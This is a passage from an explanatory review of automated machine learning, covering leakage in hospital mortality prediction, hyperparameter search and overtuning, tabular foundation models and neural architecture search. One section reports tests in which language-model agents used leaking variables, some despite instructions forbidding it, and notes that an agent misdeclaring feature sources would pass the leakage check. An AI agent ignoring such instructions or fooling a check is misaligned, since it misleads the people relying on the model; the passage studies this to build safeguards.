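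| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| With the leak | 0.95 | 0.57 |

AUROC could not have risen by more than 0.10, however strong the leak, because it was already at 0.90.

Switching to AUPRC doesn't solve the problem. When Bao and colleagues had the greedy search maximise AUPRC, it again selected every leaking variable in all ten runs, and just as early. The inflation in AUPRC becomes visible only when someone removes the suspect columns, refits the model and compares the scores. McDermott and colleagues show that AUPRC can also favour improvements for groups in which the outcome is more common. Leakage can inflate net benefit too, which rose from 0.0085 to 0.0138 at a 5% threshold on MIMIC-IV.

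### What language-model agents did

Bao and colleagues gave the synthetic task to agents that could explore the data with code before choosing features. In one version, they asked the agent for the highest AUROC without saying when the prediction was due. In another, they told it to predict at admission and use no later information. In August they also tried adding a warning that a program would check for leakage, and then letting the agent revise its work using the program's feedback. The table shows how many runs used a leaking variable.

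| Date (2026) | Model | No prediction time stated | Told to predict at admission | Also warned of a check | Feedback from the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | DeepSeek V3 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| August | GPT-4o | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| September | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not run | Not run |
| September | GPT-6-astra | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not run | Not run |
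| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | Not run |

The older models in the August runs sometimes leaked even though the instructions ruled it out. The two newer models with ten runs each leaked in every run without the instruction and in none with it. Whether that was the agents' mistake is debatable, because nobody had told them when the prediction was due, and length of stay is a good variable for some purposes, such as analyzing past deaths. A careful data scientist would probably have asked. Claude Fable 5.1 came close to asking. It confirmed that the late variables raised AUROC, then left them out because a hospital would not know them at admission.

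The samples are small: ten clean runs out of ten are compatible with a true leakage rate as high as 31%, and we can learn very little from three. Claude also ran through a chat interface instead of the program that ran the other agents. In an earlier test with a different Claude model and a different version of the task, all four runs leaked. The full logs of the August runs no longer exist. In September, the team gave DeepSeek more steps after nine of the 20 answers in a first batch were unreadable, though the readable ones showed the same pattern. Because the models, their interfaces and the test program all changed between the two months, we can't conclude from the table that newer models follow the instruction better.

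All the runs in the table used synthetic patients, because Bao and colleagues sent no real patient data to outside companies. They ran a small local model once on the Chinese records. Without further instruction, it used leaking variables and reached an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 when those variables were removed. When told to predict at admission, it left them out. Independent clinicians and statisticians have not yet validated the rules or the labels that define a leak. I would therefore rely most on the greedy search result, which Bao and colleagues repeated on all three sources and which agrees with what the score rewards.

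### Checking where each feature comes from

The leakage check in LeakBench depends on provenance, meaning the record of which source columns went into each feature. It works like this:

1. A person fixes the prediction time, such as the moment of admission.
2. A person labels each source column 1 if its value is available by then and 0 if it isn't. Age gets a 1 and length of stay gets a 0.
3. The agent submits its model with a list of features. For each feature it has built itself, it names the source columns.
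4. The program gives each built feature the lowest label among its sources. A "risk score" made from age and length of stay gets a 0.
5. If the agent names no source for a built feature, the program gives that feature a 0 too.
6. The program rejects the model if any feature has a 0. It then refits the same pipeline without those features, to measure how much of the score came from them.

A simpler safeguard is a list of forbidden column names. Bao and colleagues tested the list and the provenance check by renaming the columns without changing the data. One scheme replaced the names with meaningless codes, and another renamed length of stay "severity_index". The greedy search chose the same leaking columns as before because it uses only the column values. The list caught the leak in ten of ten runs with the original names and in none after either renaming, while the provenance check caught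 it every time. The list also missed a combined score that included a leaking column. The provenance check rejected that score whether or not the agent had declared the source. Agents do build combined features. In one early run, a Claude model included a leaking variable in a count.

The leak was easy to fix. A program that dropped the rejected features and refitted the model removed it in all ten runs, and AUPRC fell from 0.466 to 0.277. Having a language model repair its own work gave about the same result, so Bao and colleagues conclude that it adds nothing on a task this simple. When an agent makes the repairs, the wording of the feedback matters. In three runs with a small model, the agent never fixed the leak when told only of the failure, but always did when told the rule about prediction time, even though the feedback named no columns.

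Bao and colleagues list the check's limits. It relies on the sources the agent declares, so an agent that names age as the source of a feature actually built from length of stay will pass, unless the system also reads the sources from the code as it runs. It misses leakage inside the agent's preparation code, such as smoothing a series of blood pressures with readings from both before and after the prediction time. It also can't detect an outcome that is wrongly defined or dated.

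The method also depends on the labels from step 2. Nobody has to list the forbidden features in advance, which Bao and colleagues count as an advantage, but someone still has to find out when each source column becomes available. That is most of the work, and it is easy to get wrong. For the Chinese hospitals, Bao and colleagues label a diagnosis as available at admission if the record marks it as present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues warn against this shortcut, because under American rules coders add that mark only after they have coded the diagnosis, and a patient can arrive with pneumonia that isn't coded until after discharge. If Chinese hospitals work in a similar way, some of the features labelled as available at admission would not exist when the model makes its prediction.

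Stricter checks are possible, but they reject more good work. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) presents one for trading software, where a strategy can look profitable in tests on past prices because its code used prices from later dates. The check tracks when each value became available through every step of the calculation. It caught all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of 20 clean programs. All 15 were deliberately awkward cases, such as a formula that subtracts a future price from itself, so false alarms would probably be much rarer on ordinary code.

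### What fixed code does better than people

Preventing some kinds of leakage is a good reason to automate. Selecting features on the full dataset is a mistake in the order of operations, and software can perform them in the right order every time. Papoutsoglou, Karaglani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated machine learning optimizes and accelerates predictive modeling*, make this argument from three COVID-19 omics datasets, which measure hundreds or thousands of molecules in each sample. With so many features and so few patients, many correlations arise by chance.

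The analyses used an AutoML product called JADBio, which treats filling in missing values, selecting features and fitting the model as a single unit. In each round of cross-validation, it repeats all of these steps on the training part alone, so the left-out patients never influence which molecules it picks. Users don't control the order of the steps, so they can't get it wrong. The analyses took between 8 and 73 minutes.

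One of the datasets came from an earlier study of 31 patients, 13 of them with severe disease. The original researchers' model used 29 molecules and had an estimated AUROC of 0.975, but it reached only 0.875 on ten new patients. JADBio's model used 15 molecules, with an estimate of 0.951 and a result of 0.917 on the same ten patients. The smaller drop is weak evidence for Papoutsoglou and colleagues' view that JADBio's estimates are less inflated. The ten patients include four severe cases and six others, which makes 24 pairs of one severe and one other case. AUROC is the share of these pairs that a model ranks correctly, so the original model got 21 right and JADBio's got 22. On the two larger datasets, JADBio's models performed about as well as estimated on the patients set aside for validation, but those patients came from the same studies as the training data. Several members of Papoutsoglou's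 team also work for the company that makes JADBio.

The argument doesn't depend on these results, because the arithmetic of chance correlations shows why the order matters. But it applies only to mistakes in procedure. JADBio cannot detect that a column was filled in after a patient died. Papoutsoglou and colleagues say that people must still collect and prepare the data and turn the scientific question into a prediction task.

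The advantage also depends on the code being fixed, and an agent writes new code each time. *SemPipes* (2026), a paper on building pipelines with language models, reports leakage in several pipelines written by the agents AIDE and CatDB. Both tended to reproduce leaks found in solutions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The paper describes this as a superficial look, not a systematic count. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, gives a plausible reason: language models learn from public code, much of which evaluates models on the test set while still choosing between them.

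Roth proposes making agents and people work through a library that enforces the correct order of steps. The library records which rows belong to the training, validation and test sets. It won't fit a model to data that haven't gone through this split, and it allows only one final assessment on each test set. This would stop an agent from using the test outcomes to select features, as long as the agent stays within the library and a single session. The agent could still use a discharge code, because the code was in the table before the split. Roth has not yet tested whether the library reduces mistakes.

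### Checks to make before a search starts

Software can therefore handle the order of operations, but a person has to find out what the columns mean and when their values become available. The best time to do this is before the search, when nobody has a good score they would be reluctant to give up.

1. **Write down the prediction time and the use.** For the hospital this might be "at 8 a.m. each day, to decide whom a doctor sees first". Put the same sentence in the instructions to an agent, since it made the difference between ten leaks and none for two of the models above.

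2. **Find out when each value reaches the computer.** Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time the system stored a value, not the time the value describes. A blood sample from 7 a.m. is no use at 8 if the result arrives at 10. Ask the nurses, clerks and database staff who create the records, and leave out any column whose origin nobody can explain.

3. **Compare the table with the records of current patients.** Pull the same columns for people who are in the hospital now. A column that is full for past patients and empty for current ones probably gets its values later. This won't catch columns that staff fill in early and revise after discharge, so ask about those separately.

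4. **Look for repeated people and copied rows, then split to match the use.** Keep all of a patient's admissions together if the model will meet new patients, hold out whole hospitals if it will move to new ones, and test on later dates if it will predict the future. Default random splits do none of this. *bioLeak* (2026), a free package for biomedical data, can search for duplicates and for columns with a suspicious link to the outcome.

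5. **Put the test set where the search can't reach it.** With an agent, that means a separate location it has no permission to read. Do this before anyone selects features or encodes categories by outcome. If an analyst filters 10,000 molecules down to 50 using all the patients and then uploads the 50 to an AutoML tool, the tool's cross-validation can't undo the leak.

6. **Test each column alone on the training data.** If one column predicts death almost as well as a full model, find out why before going further. Weak leaks like the corneal injury will pass this test, so it can't replace the second check.

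7. **Record the answers.** Ramadan and colleagues suggest a short statement of where each group of variables comes from and when it becomes available. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a longer form with 21 questions, which asks researchers to argue that each type of leakage is absent. Whoever reviews the model later can then check those reasons against the data.

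## Running the search for a model and judging its score

Once the table is free of leaks and someone has chosen what to optimise, the software can start trying models. It returns the one with the best validation score. That score is usually too high because it is partly due to luck. Sometimes the search has also passed over a better model. How serious these problems are depends on how the search works and how many cases there are to learn from.

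### The choice as an optimisation problem

Like Auto-WEKA, a search program can choose the algorithm and its hyperparameters together. With *k*-fold cross-validation, the problem is to find

best (A, λ) = arg min (1/k) × [L₁(A, λ) + L₂(A, λ) + … + Lₖ(A, λ)]

Here A is an algorithm from a fixed list and λ is a set of values for its hyperparameters. Lᵢ(A, λ) is the error on the *i*th left-out part of the data. "Arg min" means the pair that makes the average error smallest. To maximise AUROC, the program can use 1 − AUROC as the error.

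The only way to learn the error of an algorithm with given hyperparameter values is to fit the models. Ten algorithms with five hyperparameters each, and five possible values per hyperparameter, give 31,250 configurations. Scoring them all with five-fold cross-validation would take 156,250 fits, or 18 days at ten seconds a fit.

The hospital wants the lowest error on future patients, but the formula includes only past ones. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) point out in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* that no program can directly minimise the error on future patients, so every search minimises a noisy estimate of it.

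### How programs choose what to try

Random search draws each configuration at random from ranges that someone has set. If 5% of all configurations are good enough, 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random search is also more efficient than a regular grid when only some hyperparameters matter. If there are two hyperparameters and only one matters, nine points on a three-by-three grid test three values of that one, while nine random points test nine. But random search doesn't use the results of earlier draws to choose later ones.

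Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. The program fits a surrogate model, which is a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of an untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries the configuration with the highest expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which the new score would beat the current best, with a worse score counting as zero. If the surrogate predicts a score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the best score so far is *s*, then

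EI = (μ − s) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − s)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best AUROC so far is 0.85. A configuration close to ones already tried has a predicted score of 0.85 with an uncertainty of 0.01, so its expected improvement is 0.004. Another, in an unexplored region, has a predicted score of 0.84 with an uncertainty of 0.04. Its expected improvement is 0.011, so the program tries this one.

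Successive halving saves time by stopping training early for candidates that look poor. Despite the name, many versions keep only the best third after each round. The example below starts with 81 configurations of a neural network and measures training in epochs, which are complete passes through the training data.

| Round | Configurations | Epochs for each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
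| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search takes 405 epochs, against 81 × 81 = 6,561 for training every configuration in full. If the program resumes training each survivor instead of restarting it, the total falls to 297. The method relies on early scores to predict later ones, but they don't always do so. A network with a low learning rate improves slowly and may be eliminated in the first round, even though it would have scored best after full training. Some versions limit the number of patients in the training data instead of the number of epochs. That would be risky for the hospital, because a ninth of its training data contains about two deaths.

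A search can also begin with a list of configurations that did well on other datasets. According to *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026), AutoGluon has shipped with such a list since version 1.0, based on results on about 200 datasets. The paper's own program, PriorTune, bases its list on results on 4,000 artificial tables. On a new dataset, it only has to fit the 25 or so configurations on the list. On the TabArena benchmark, these lists beat much longer lists of random configurations.

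### Combining the candidates

A search produces dozens of fitted models, and an average of several usually predicts better than the best one alone. A common way to build this average is greedy ensembling, which starts with the model that has the best validation score. The program then tries adding each model to the average in turn, including those already in it, and keeps whichever addition improves the validation score most. After a fixed number of rounds, it weights each model by the number of times it picked that model. If ten rounds pick model A six times, C three times and B once, the final prediction is 60% A, 30% C and 10% B. C can get more weight than B even if B is better by itself, because C makes different mistakes from A.

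In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters on 51 datasets. They gave most algorithms a default configuration and 200 random ones. With ensembling, the three best algorithms were TabM and RealMLP, which are neural networks, and LightGBM, which builds gradient-boosted trees. These are long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. When only the best single configuration of each algorithm was used, all three fell behind CatBoost, another program for boosted trees.

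Ensembling slows prediction because every model in the ensemble has to run. In later TabArena results from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), it increased RealMLP's prediction time from 0.7 to 12 seconds per 1,000 rows.

Ensembling also gives the search more chances to find a good score by luck. *GeNeX* (2026), a paper on this problem in neural networks, calculates that a program that trains 200 networks and checks each one after every one of 50 epochs has compared 10,000 versions on the same validation data before it starts building the ensemble. Erickson and colleagues noticed that the models with the largest weights in the ensemble were not always the best on test data. They suspect that greedy ensembling favours models whose validation scores are better than their test scores.

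### Models that predict without training

A tabular foundation model skips most of the search. Its developers train one large neural network on a huge number of tables, and it can then make predictions on a new table without further training. A hospital would enter the records and outcomes of its 1,000 past patients, along with a new patient's record, and get back an estimate of the new patient's risk. The network uses the past records as examples without changing its weights, much as a language model uses examples in a prompt.

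Kumo Tabular, a family of such models from the chip company Nvidia, learned entirely from artificial tables. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, explain how their program makes one:

1. It draws a random network of causes and effects, and places the features and the outcome at random points in it. A feature can therefore be a cause of the outcome or a consequence.
2. It picks random functions to link the points and passes random values through them.
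3. It adds the faults of real data, such as measurement noise, rounded numbers and missing values. In some tables, a laboratory value appears only for patients with a certain diagnosis.
4. It hides the outcomes of some rows, and the network learns to predict them from the rest.

The largest Kumo model was trained on roughly 140 million of these tables. In effect, it has learned to weigh the many processes that could have produced a table by how well they fit the labelled rows. Training took about 11,600 GPU hours, but users don't have to repeat it.

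Users tune foundation models little or not at all, so they have fewer chances to pick a lucky configuration. That risk returns if they try six of these models and keep the one with the best validation score. Leakage is also still a risk, because most of these models ignore column names and would use a discharge code as readily as a greedy search does. *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026), however, has an agent use the names to prepare the data.

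### How AutoGluon compares with foundation models

TabArena is the main public benchmark for this comparison. Erickson and colleagues went through 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. The benchmark rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. An untuned random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, has a rating of 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected 10 wins for every loss. The table gives some of the September 2026 results from Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN. Times are in seconds per 1,000 rows, and for TabPFN "training" means reading the labelled rows.

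| Model | Elo | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1,910 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, non-commercial preset | 1,786 | 14.5 | 0.8 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, extreme preset | 1,737 | 11.6 | 0.6 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,474 | 2,951 | 12.0 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,404 | 417 | 2.6 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,394 | 1,346 | 0.3 |
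| LightGBM, default settings | 1,178 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

TabPFN-3.5 leads AutoGluon's extreme preset by about 130 points, so it should win about two comparisons in three. Its lead over a tuned LightGBM ensemble is larger, so it should win more than nine in ten of those, with a tiny fraction of the training time. By October, the largest Kumo model had taken first place, but Qu and colleagues report that its 95% interval overlaps that of the runner-up, LimiX-2, and that the two models beat each other about equally often.

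AutoGluon now combines foundation models that other people have trained in advance, though, so it is no longer a rival approach. According to its release notes, *Version 1.6.0*, these models now lead the extreme preset, alongside a version of LightGBM. AutoGluon 1.3, which Erickson and colleagues used as their reference in 2025, fitted conventional models for four hours and combined them.

Several of TabArena's maintainers work for Prior Labs, and another co-wrote the Kumo paper, so the people who run the benchmark aren't neutral. The code is public, so others can check the results, but a user still has reason to ask whether the ranking holds on other kinds of data.

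### Whether the rankings carry over to real use

Two papers from June 2026 suggest that the rankings carry over only in part. In *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*, Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026) at the software company SAP compared seven models on 557 prediction tasks from the company's internal business data. The models that led on public data did worse on these tasks than an untuned random forest. Only AutoGluon ranked about equally well on public and SAP data, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its mix of models and thorough feature preparation.

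The business tables contained far more text and codes, more categories to predict and more change over time. A material number such as 1000023 can mean a turbine for one customer and a cardboard box for another, and a model given only the number can't distinguish the two.

Nobody outside SAP can check these results because the data are private. SAP also made ConTextTab, one of the stronger models in the test. Kim and colleagues used TabPFN-2.5, which is several versions old, and default preparation for all models, so the newest models might do better. The result is still a good reason to include a random forest in any comparison, since it takes very little computing power to run.

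*Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", and the paper uses it for tasks where a random test split is appropriate. Some other tasks, such as blocking fraud as it happens, need a split by date. Others need a grouped split, which holds out whole groups, such as hospitals or countries.

Foundation models were significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional model on another fifth. They did clearly worse on the remaining 42 datasets. Having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split each predicted a poor result for foundation models, after the analysis controlled for the other dataset properties.

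Using the wrong test split also changed which model came out ahead. On two grouped datasets, the paper compared model rankings under a grouped split and a random one, and found rank correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60. The random split therefore reversed about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons on one dataset and a fifth on the other. A group of hospitals that used a random split to choose a model for a new hospital could easily have chosen the wrong model.

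Newer models have narrowed the gap. The largest Kumo model now leads BeyondArena overall, with TabPFN-3.5 close behind. Qu and colleagues report that Kumo still ranks lowest on grouped splits and very large tables, and Chistyakov and colleagues found that a LightGBM ensemble using their list of configurations outperformed Kumo on grouped, temporal and large datasets. The ensemble also makes a single prediction in 4 milliseconds, while the Kumo models take 81 to 236. A foundation model is a sensible first choice for a table of 1,000 patients from one hospital. If the model must work at other hospitals, developers can use the benchmarks only to make a shortlist, and they have to compare the candidates on data from hospitals not used in training.

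### Why the best validation score is too high

Suppose a search compares 100 candidates that are all equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80. Each validation score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to score

0.80 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.85

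The search appears to have improved the score by 0.05, but it has found no better model. With ten candidates the winner would appear to score 0.83, and with 1,000 about 0.865. Most of the inflation comes early in the search, so even a modest search produces it.

In this example every candidate is equally good, so the hospital can't pick a worse one, but it expects too much of the model it picks. If one of the 100 had a true AUROC of 0.81, it would get the top score only about 3% of the time, because any of the other 99 could score higher by chance. Four times as much validation data would halve the error from 0.02 to 0.01, but the better model would still get the top score only about 8% of the time.

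The hospital's errors would be much larger. By a standard approximation, if the true AUROC is 0.80, an estimate from 18 deaths and 882 survivors has an error of about 0.06. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 180 deaths.

Selection bias is smaller for real candidates than for those in the example, because real candidates' errors aren't independent. They are all scored on the same validation patients, so if the patients who died happen to be easy to recognise, every score goes up. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins. If it accounts for three quarters of the variance, the selection bias halves, from 0.05 to 0.025.

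### Overtuning

Schneider and colleagues give separate names to an inflated score and a bad choice. They follow the leader of a search, meaning the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Each time a new configuration takes the lead, its validation error is lower than the last leader's, but its true error may be higher. They define:

- Overtuning = true error of the current leader − lowest true error of any leader so far
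- Relative overtuning = overtuning / (true error of the first configuration − lowest true error of any leader so far)
- Meta-overfitting = true error of the current leader − its validation error

The first configuration is usually the default. Here is an invented search with four successive leaders:

| Leader | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.25 |
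| Third | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Overtuning is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02. At its best, the search had reduced the true error by 0.10, so relative overtuning is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, meaning that the search then lost a fifth of that improvement. A relative overtuning above 1 would mean the search ended with a worse model than it started with. Meta-overfitting is 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05. In the example with 100 equal candidates, meta-overfitting is also about 0.05, but overtuning is zero.

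Schneider and colleagues then reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies, using results on separate test data to estimate the true errors. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. But about 10% ended with a worse configuration than the one they started with.

These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning achieved almost nothing. No leader in those runs improved on the start by more than 0.001, and dividing by such a small gain would make relative overtuning meaningless. The 10% therefore corresponds to about 6% of all runs, plus an unknown number of excluded runs that never improved and then got worse.

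The amount of overtuning varied widely across the seven studies. One showed almost none, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% of runs ended worse than they started.

### What makes overtuning worse

One of the seven studies varied the conditions systematically, with 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each on ten yes-or-no prediction problems. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to these runs. The table shows the models' coefficients as ratios. The first column of numbers compares the odds of any overtuning, and the second the size of relative overtuning when it occurred.

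| Condition | Compared with | Odds | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rows | 500 rows | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | One validation split | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | One validation split | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Optimising AUROC | Optimising accuracy | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| Optimising log loss | Optimising accuracy | 1.2 | 0.46 |
| Neural network | Elastic net | 3.3 | 3.4 |
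| XGBoost | Elastic net | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| CatBoost | Elastic net | 5.0 | 15 |

Small datasets and a single validation split increase the risk because they make scores noisier. Flexible algorithms also increase it, while elastic net, a form of regression that keeps its coefficients small, leaves much less room to overfit during the search. Longer searches also increased the risk, though the effect levelled off.

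CatBoost's relative overtuning is high, but it is measured as a share of the gain from tuning, which is small because CatBoost's default settings are already good. On TabArena, tuning adds only 27 Elo points to CatBoost, compared with 184 for RealMLP. Losing a large share of CatBoost's small gain may not matter much, and a hospital could reasonably leave CatBoost at its defaults.

The log loss results support using log loss for the search and then comparing the leading models by net benefit. Compared with random search, Bayesian optimisation slightly increased the odds of overtuning, but made the overtuning about a quarter smaller when it happened. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate model smooths out some of the noise.

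Not every study finds a large gap between validation and test results. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) followed several search methods for 200 evaluations. Validation and test results improved together, with only small gaps late in the search.

### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies help the search choose a better model, while others give a less biased score for the chosen model. The table shows how many models a program must fit to compare 100 configurations, not counting the final refits.

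| Remedy | Models to fit | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| One validation split, for comparison | 100 | |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 500 | Choice |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 2,500 | Choice |
| A new random validation split for each configuration | 100 | Choice, in some cases |
| Early stopping of the search | Fewer | Mainly cost |
| Nested cross-validation, five parts inside and outside | 2,500 | Reported score |
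| A test set used once | No extra search, but fewer data for it | Reported score |

Repeated cross-validation has the best evidence. The results from Schneider and colleagues support it, and *Beyond IID* found that on datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times consistently gave better test results than doing eight-fold cross-validation once. It takes a lot of computation on large datasets, but those need it least. Fitting models to the hospital's 900 patients would take seconds.

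Reshuffling means drawing a new validation split for every configuration. It takes no extra computation and stops one odd split from deciding the search. When the search used a single validation split and AUROC, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23%, and the final choice was closer to the best configuration tried. Across all conditions, however, it made overtuning slightly more common. It also increased meta-overfitting by 0.05, probably because it makes the candidates' errors more independent. A team that reshuffles may get a better model with a more inflated score, which makes a separate test even more important.

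An option that takes less computation is to resample predictions the program has already stored. When PriorTune selects configurations for its list, it draws 16 random resamples of the validation rows and favors configurations that do well across them. In tests on artificial tables, this step alone closed 60 to 84% of the gap between a plain greedy selection and the full method.

Early stopping ends the search when further improvement is likely to be noise. Its effect on overtuning was small, though Schneider and colleagues could test it only with five-fold cross-validation, where there was less overtuning to prevent. Stopping too soon can also miss a better configuration. In an earlier study they cite, setting aside extra data only for choosing among the finalists did harm because it left less data for the search.

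Nested cross-validation runs the entire search several times. The program splits the data into five outer parts, leaves one out, runs the search with its own inner cross-validation on the other four, and scores the winning model on the part it left out. It repeats this for each outer part. Since the left-out patients play no role in choosing the winning model, luck in the search can't inflate the average score. Each round may pick a different model, so the average score measures how well the search procedure works, rather than how good any one model is. For the hospital, this is far better than a test set with two deaths, because all 20 deaths count towards the score.

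A test set used once is simpler, and it tests the actual model. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks to measure the harm from using a test set more than once. They compared choosing the best of 30 configurations on validation data with choosing it on the test data. Using the test data inflated the score significantly on all five tasks. But for 20 of the 24 combinations of network and task in their main comparison, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On the two image tasks, both methods often picked the same configuration, and the ranking of the networks barely changed.

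Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers may tune on test data if they say so. That is reasonable for ranking networks that were all tuned this way, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs to know how many deaths its model will miss. Their main experiments also tried only 30 configurations, while an AutoML system may try thousands. The inflation in scores was largest relative to the noise on a language task with only about 4,000 examples, so a hospital with 1,000 patients should not tune on its test data.

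### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer can learn very little from a single validation score. Most of the information described below is already in the search logs, if the developers have kept them.

- The number of configurations tried, including abandoned searches and any that people tried by hand. Saved checkpoints and ensemble candidates count too.
- The results of the default configuration and of a simple model, such as logistic regression or an untuned random forest, on the same test data as the winner. If the winner is only slightly better, the simpler model may be the safer choice.
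- Validation and outer test scores for each successive leader. If the test score falls while the validation score rises, the search has overtuned. Developers should make this comparison inside nested cross-validation, because using the final test set to decide where to stop would spoil it.
- How the developers split the data, for both the search and the test, and why that matches the intended use.
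- The number of cases with the outcome in the test set, and a confidence interval for the score. An AUROC from two deaths is close to worthless, however high it is.
- How often the test set has produced a score, and who or what could read it. If the developers changed the model after seeing a test result, they need new test data.
- How often the same configuration wins when the developers change the random split. If the winner changes nearly every time, the leading candidates are probably about equally good, and the team can choose among them by speed or ease of explanation.
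- Exactly what will go into use: one model or an ensemble, which software version and preset, and whether anyone refitted it after the test.

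## Automating the design of neural networks

The searches in the last section mostly choose among existing algorithms for data in rows and columns. For images and sound, the usual model is a deep neural network, whose designer must choose how many layers it has, what each layer does and how the layers connect. Neural architecture search automates these choices. Elsken and colleagues divide it into three parts: the search space is the set of networks the program may build, the search strategy is the method for choosing which one to try next, and the performance estimate is a measure of how well a candidate works, preferably obtained without training it in full.

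### The three parts of a search

People design the search space, usually starting from networks that already work well. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting trade-off in *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers*. A small space built from good human choices is easy to search but unlikely to contain anything new, while a large space of basic parts could contain a real discovery but takes much longer to explore. The most popular compromise is the cell-based space, in which the program designs only a small block, the cell, and stacks copies of it in a skeleton that people have fixed in advance. The program picks the cell's operations from a short list. These include convolution, which slides a small filter across the image to detect a pattern; pooling, which summarises neighbouring values; and skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged.

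The first famous search strategy was reinforcement learning. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. Their program trained each design for 50 epochs, treated its validation accuracy as a reward, and adjusted the controller to make high-scoring choices more likely. It trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs.

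An evolutionary search keeps a population of networks. It copies a good one, makes a small random change to the copy, trains it and adds it to the population. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) introduced a version that removes the oldest networks instead of the worst, which limits how long one lucky score can influence the search. In the paper's controlled comparison, evolution was somewhat faster than reinforcement learning and produced equally good networks in the end.

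Both strategies required a lot of computation because they trained every candidate separately. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network, the supernet, that contains all the candidates as parts. The program then scores each candidate using the supernet's weights. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimate that such shortcuts reduce computation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the scores are a less accurate guide to how each candidate would perform if trained separately.

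### DARTS step by step

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, turned the choice of operations into something a program can adjust gradually, like the weights of a network. The name stands for "differentiable architecture search". It works like this:

1. **Lay out the cell.** The cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes, and each node can receive data from both inputs and from every earlier node. Each connection starts with eight candidate operations: four kinds of convolution, two of pooling, a skip connection, and "zero", which means no connection.

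2. **Mix the operations.** Instead of choosing one operation, each connection runs all of them and adds up the results in proportion to their shares. Each operation *o* has an adjustable number α, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

   share of *o* = exp(α of *o*) / sum of exp(α) over all the candidates

3. **Train on two sets of data.** The program has to find the best α for the mixture and the best weights *w* for the operations inside it. The problem has two levels:

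   choose α to minimise L_val(w\*(α), α), where w\*(α) is the *w* that minimises L_train(w, α)

L_train and L_val are the errors on the training and validation data. Solving this exactly would require fully training the supernet after every change to α. DARTS instead estimates the result of that training from a single step, adjusts α, then *w*, and repeats.

4. **Discretise.** Each node keeps its two strongest incoming connections, and each of those keeps only its strongest operation other than zero.

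5. **Retrain.** The program throws away the supernet's weights, builds a larger network from the finished cell and trains it from scratch.

Here is an invented connection with three candidates:

| Operation | α | exp(α) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1.0 | 2.72 | 44% |
| Skip connection | 0.8 | 2.23 | 36% |
| Pooling | 0.2 | 1.22 | 20% |

In step 4 the convolution wins and the other 56% of the mixture disappears, although the supernet had adapted to all three operations.

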